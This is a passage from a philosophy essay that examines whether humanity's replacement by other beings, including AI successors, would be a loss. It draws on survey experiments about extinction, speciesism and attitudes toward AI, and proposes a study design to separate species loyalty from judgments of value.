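That claim implies that the world can be better with a less happy human than with a happier raccoon person. For example, if the raccoon person's life is worth 100 and being human adds 10 to a life's value, a human life otherwise worth 91 counts as 101. The bonus also wouldn't always favour keeping humans, since a successor whose life was worth 111 would still be an improvement on a human whose life was worth 110 including the bonus. To rule out the handover whatever the successors were like, the bonus would have to be unlimited, and then a human life barely worth living would outweigh any amount of happiness in non-human lives.

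Someone who puts humans first also has to explain why a raccoon philosopher would be wrong to claim the same bonus for her own species. A religious believer might answer that God chose humans for a special role. But if the relationship with God is what matters, another species could have had it, and a fair comparison should include it in the raccoon people's history. If God's choice matters because it fell on humans, the believer has rejected species-neutrality, and the case for doing so depends on the case for the religion.

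Williams avoids this difficulty by denying that the two worlds can be compared from a neutral standpoint. If he is right, people's calm about the case where other beings evolved instead of humans isn't evidence that the two worlds are equally good.

The drawback of this reply is that it reduces Parfit's claim about the gap between the two wars to a statement of what matters to us. Someone who accepts the reply can refuse the handover and call Shiller disloyal for recommending it. But she can't say he has overlooked something that makes a human world better, and she would have to accept that the tortoise people may put themselves first too.

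## How people judge extinction, and what their judgments show

The claims so far about how people react to the four cases rest mostly on informal impressions. Psychologists have measured some of the judgments involved, but mainly for cases in which humans go extinct and no one replaces them.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked three groups of people online whether human extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither.

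| Group | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Only 42 people in the three groups called extinction good, too few to tell whether any of them had successors in mind. The 2024 group also rated how bad extinction would be, averaging 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 7.

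The 2022 group rated possible reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that the world would lose all human progress, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the event would cause pain to the people it killed.

Happy successors would meet some of these concerns better than others. The handover causes no such pain, and progress could continue if the successors took it up. It is less clear whether they would count as the future generations we have a duty to protect. Shiller, who calls them our progeny, would presumably count them. But a participant who thinks that only humans count could also have endorsed that duty as a reason, so the ratings don't show how many participants cared about the species itself.

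Most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering, though the question mentioned no catastrophe. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought both were bad. So they object to more than the pain, though they may still be objecting to early death, as with Levy's painless asteroid.

People's answers about what society should do are harder to reconcile. In the 2022 group, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the 2024 group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 20%,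 but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Yet those people gave extinction no higher priority relative to other issues than the other participants did. They may not base their priorities on any view of how bad extinction would be.

### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

Schubert and colleagues had already tested Parfit's comparison in 2019. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. One group of 183 Americans answered only general questions, and 78% of them thought extinction would be bad. The rest ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the gap between the first two or the last two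 was greater. Those who chose the gap between the two catastrophes found extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants read one of four changed versions. In the first, the catastrophes killed zebras, and in the second, they left people unable to have children. The third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The fourth described that future as very long and better than today in every way, without war, crime or sadness.

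The table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The last column shows results for a separate sample of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
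| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every change raised the share, although the American result for the version without children could be due to chance.

The task measures how bad people think the end of a species is relative to the deaths. L is again the value the world loses if everyone now alive dies, and X is whatever else it loses if humanity never recovers. The first gap is 0.8L and the second is 0.2L + X, so the second is greater only if X is more than 0.6L.

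This makes the zebra result less odd. Suppose someone values all zebra lives at 1 and the survival of the species at another 1, and values all human lives at 1,000 and the survival of humanity at 500. For zebras, X is 1, which is above the threshold of 0.6L, or 0.6, but for humans X is 500, which is below the threshold of 600. She therefore finds zebra extinction uniquely bad and human extinction not, even though she cares 500 times as much about humanity's survival as about the zebras'. Similarly, the three quarters of the British group who chose the first gap in the original version could still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

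### The species or its future

In both countries, about 27 percentage points more people found extinction uniquely bad in the version with the very good future than in the version with the reminder. The description of the future shouldn't make much difference to people who care only that humans go on existing, so the quality of that future evidently matters to many people. In the group of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

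This doesn't make them total utilitarians. The same Americans were lukewarm about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Perhaps, much like Frick, they want a good future without thinking that each extra happy life improves it.

The results don't show whether it matters to people that those living in that future are human, because humans live in the good future in every version where humanity survives. People given the version with the very good future were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have reacted to that loss rather than to the loss of happiness.

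It would help to add a fourth outcome, in which the catastrophe kills everyone but another intelligent species inherits our libraries and enjoys the same wonderful future. Someone who rates this about as good as humanity's recovery cares mainly about the future, while someone who rates it about as bad as an empty world wants that future to include humans, or something only humans could provide.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that lay views about extinction may be rather unstable, since a reminder changed many answers. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that reflection moves people towards Parfit's answer. This result is not evidence about whom they would accept as successors.

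### Polls about AI

Surveys that ask directly whether people would accept replacement by AI, enhanced humans or another species are hard to find. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, asked Americans about banning sentient and smarter-than-human AI, a question about whether such minds should exist. Polls from 2026 mostly measure fear of AI or dislike of living with it.

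Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In an earlier poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), only 17% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly beneficial to people, while 69% expected it to be mostly harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the firm for giving prominence to the 69% figure, on the grounds that the question was a "science-fiction hypothetical".

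Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a later Blue Rose poll that comes closer to these thought experiments because it asked roughly 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies would consider a success. Of the respondents, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

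Even more people would probably reject complete replacement, but these answers don't establish that. People may object to living under AI because they would lose their jobs and their say in public life. Someone can hate that prospect without objecting to the handover case, or object only to the handover.

### Humans, chimpanzees and Atlans

The best evidence about whether species membership itself matters to people comes from experiments about rescue. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants in total. In one, participants read about humans and chimpanzees with various levels of mental capacity and decided which of two individuals should get a life-saving medicine. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, 70% favoured the human, 27% thought it equally right to save either, and 3% favoured the chimpanzee. Even when the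 chimpanzee had higher capacities, 53% favoured the human.

Another study used extraterrestrials called Atlans, who typically had language, culture and politics. Across four dilemmas between a human and an Atlan, 55% favoured the human, 36% would flip a coin, and 9% favoured the Atlan. The average answer was close to a coin flip when the Atlan had advanced capacities and the human only basic ones.

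These participants were judging whom to help, so their answers could express loyalty rather than a view about V. Caviola and colleagues distinguish the two. Under species-relativism, everyone should put members of their own species first, so a chimpanzee should favour chimpanzees. Under species-absolutism, humans are more valuable because they are human, so even a chimpanzee should favour humans.

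To separate these views, the researchers described an accident that trapped humans and chimpanzees of similar abilities in a building. Only one rescuer could bring food, and could take it to either group. Some participants read that the rescuer was human, others that it was a chimpanzee. Many participants in these studies thought that rescuers should favour their own species, but some also tended to treat humans as more valuable in an absolute sense.

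Species-relativism is compatible with species-neutrality, because it gives members of each species an agent-relative reason to favor their own without implying that either outcome is better. Species-absolutism is much harder to reconcile with species-neutrality. So some people seem to reject species-neutrality, at least when choosing between two individuals. They might not reject it when comparing two whole histories, because rescuing one individual leaves the other as a victim, while the evolved-instead case has no victim.

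### An experiment on replacement

An experiment could test this by varying species, force and welfare separately. Every participant would read that the people of Earth stop having children and live out comfortable lives, after which newcomers settle the planet and inherit its libraries. The details would differ in three ways:

- The newcomers are humans from a forgotten colony on another planet, or an intelligent species with no human ancestors.
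- Everyone on Earth has agreed to the plan, or the newcomers have secretly made them infertile.
- The newcomers' lives are as good as ours, or much better.

This gives eight versions. With 150 participants in each, the experiment would compare 600 people who read about human newcomers with 600 who read about the other species. If their answers on a seven-point scale varied about as much as those in Coleman and colleagues' 2024 group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.28 points.

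Participants should rate how good the resulting world is, and say separately whether it is permissible to bring it about and whether they would regret it. People who accept species-neutrality should give the world the same rating whichever newcomers inherit it, as long as force and welfare stay the same. A person who is conservative about existing value might prefer that the people of Earth carry on rather than any of the eight versions, but dislike the arrival of human newcomers as much as that of nonhuman ones.

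The experiment could also vary the judge, as Caviola and colleagues varied the rescuer. Some participants would say how a historian from a third species ought to rate the world. If the preference for human newcomers disappears when the judge isn't human, it probably came from loyalty to one's own species.

Thought experiments about AI successors would need further versions, because humans would have made the successors. Waytz and Young (2019) describe an aversion to "playing God" that pervades people's opposition to science and technology. Someone with that aversion might accept a species that evolved but reject one that we built, even if the two lived the same lives. The aversion could also explain why people feel calm about the raccoon people and uneasy about the handover. Another version could involve artificial successors that a different civilisation made long ago, which would help separate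 a dislike of artificial minds from a dislike of our making them.

Studies that vary many features at once are practical. Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 1,163 participants to evaluate descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features, and found that each feature made harming the AI seem more wrong.

### Group bias

If the experiment found a clear preference for human newcomers, that would be a fact about the participants. It would be evidence about V only if their answers tended to respond to what makes a world good. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the errors go in different directions, so the average can be very accurate. But everyone who answers a survey about humanity is human, so averaging wouldn't remove a bias they share.

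This worry leads to a debunking argument, which is meant to discredit a belief by explaining its origin. People favour their own groups whether or not those groups deserve it, and we all belong to humanity. Caviola and colleagues cite research, partly their own, in which favouring humans had the same psychological roots as other prejudices against outsiders. If this tendency would make us prefer a human future even when another was just as good, our preference is little reason to think the human future is better. The winners' lack of regret about the Neanderthals was poor evidence for a similar reason.

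One reply is that group bias doesn't predict what people think. A simple bias towards humans, like the claim that being human adds value, doesn't explain why many people are calm about the raccoon people's world. It also doesn't explain why 85% of participants put humans first when the other species was monkeys, compared with 60% when it was Atlans whose typical members had equally basic minds. Monkeys, unlike Atlans, are related to us, so people weren't simply favouring whoever was closest to them.

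The reply shows that group bias isn't the only influence on people's judgments, but it may still be one of several. People may feel loyal to humanity only when they picture humans under threat, as in the alien case, and not when they picture a world where humans never evolved.

Defenders of the verdicts can also say that an attitude may be justified even if it comes from group feeling. Evolution probably explains why parents love their children, yet few people conclude that a father has no reason to save his daughter first. This is a good defence of loyalty, but reasons of loyalty are agent-relative, so they don't support any claim about V.

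A better defence of the verdict would give a reason that others can check. If someone prefers a human future because the successors would abandon our projects, we can ask whether that is true. The debunking argument is strongest against a feeling that humans must be there when nobody can give a further reason for it.

### The appeal of detachment

People who are content for other minds to replace us may have biases too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that many people who develop advanced AI know it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AIs would be worthy heirs resolves this conflict, because it lets developers see themselves as heroes and expect the future to be fine. The essay suggests that such ideas spread partly because they offer this relief, whether or not they are true.

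Detachment can also flatter people who have never written code. One reader of Schubert and colleagues' summary of their findings commented that moral thinking has seven stages, and that the few people who reach the seventh outgrow "species bias" and often conclude that other life would be better off without us. A single comment proves very little, but it is easy to see why people would be attracted to a view that puts them above nearly everyone else.

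Taking a detached view can make people miss things, even when vanity plays no part. A planner looking at a neighbourhood from the air may judge the traffic more fairly than the residents do, because she has no favourite street, but she can't see which bench the old men sit on. Similarly, someone who considers the next billion years from a distance may overlook what would be lost along with humanity, and mistake that oversight for fairness.

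Several readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected to its method. One thought the author should have answered the arguments for succession before explaining why people believe them, and pointed out that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Another argued in the comments that explaining beliefs almost entirely by the tension they relieve risks undermining nearly all beliefs.

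The author answered that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position on ethics and the far future, so other motives can influence their views more than when they work out whether a bridge will hold. This seems right, but it applies just as much to people who favour humans. The author also claimed that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of succession discussed. Shiller and Dietrich do defend replacement, though their proposals differ from those of the technology industry. Dietrich's essay appeared in 2007, when very few people had any tension about advanced AI to relieve.

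Shiller also gives an argument whose premises readers can check without knowing his motives, such as the claim that the last humans' sacrifice would be small. If someone merely feels, when contemplating the universe, that it doesn't matter who lives in it, readers have only that feeling to assess, and it is no better evidence than the feeling that humans must be there.

Judgments that go against a person's likely bias deserve more weight. An AI developer who would be famous for creating humanity's heirs has a reason to welcome the handover, so his judgment counts for more if he still thinks it would be a loss. People's calm about the raccoon people's world also goes against their likely bias, but it is weaker evidence because nobody has to give anything up for a world that never existed.

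### Stipulations that people don't accept

People sometimes change the story in a thought experiment, so some verdicts may not be about the scenario as written. Caviola and colleagues told participants that certain humans and chimpanzees had "the exact same mental capacities". Yet 41 of the 296 people recruited for that study, about one in seven, rated the chimpanzees' capacities at least five points lower on a scale of 100. Equal mental capacities are much easier to accept as a stipulation than a painless end to humanity.

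This problem is worse in scenarios where successors replace humans. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to be harmful, as most people in the Blue Rose poll did, won't readily believe in a kind and joyful one just because a questionnaire describes it. If she rejects the handover, she may be rejecting the harmful future she expects rather than the one described. People can also imagine successors too favorably, as when they picture the raccoon people without world wars.

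The word "human" may also skew participants' answers. Phillips argues that people use it in two senses, one for members of *Homo sapiens* and one for beings with a deep commitment to good moral values. When participants read that no human will ever live again, some may imagine a world without decency. A careful survey would use "members of our species" instead and describe the successors' morals separately.

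Researchers can ask participants what they imagined and exclude those who changed the story. Caviola and colleagues did this and found the same pattern of results with and without those participants, so disbelief about chimpanzees' minds doesn't explain that preference for humans. Stipulations also have some effect. In Schubert and colleagues' study, the description of a very good future changed many answers, which is unlikely to have happened if participants had ignored it.

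A participant may pass a comprehension check without fully accepting what the scenario stipulates. She may correctly report that the successors are happy while her reaction comes from films she has seen about robots, just as a visitor on a glass floor high above a street may know that it will hold her and still feel afraid.

The comparison with human newcomers partly controls for doubt about whether the newcomers would be happy. If a participant doubts this about all newcomers, she lowers both ratings, and her doubt largely cancels out when researchers compare them. Any extra doubt about the non-human newcomers remains, but it need not be prejudice, because she knows from experience that humans can be happy and has only the experimenter's word that the non-humans can be.
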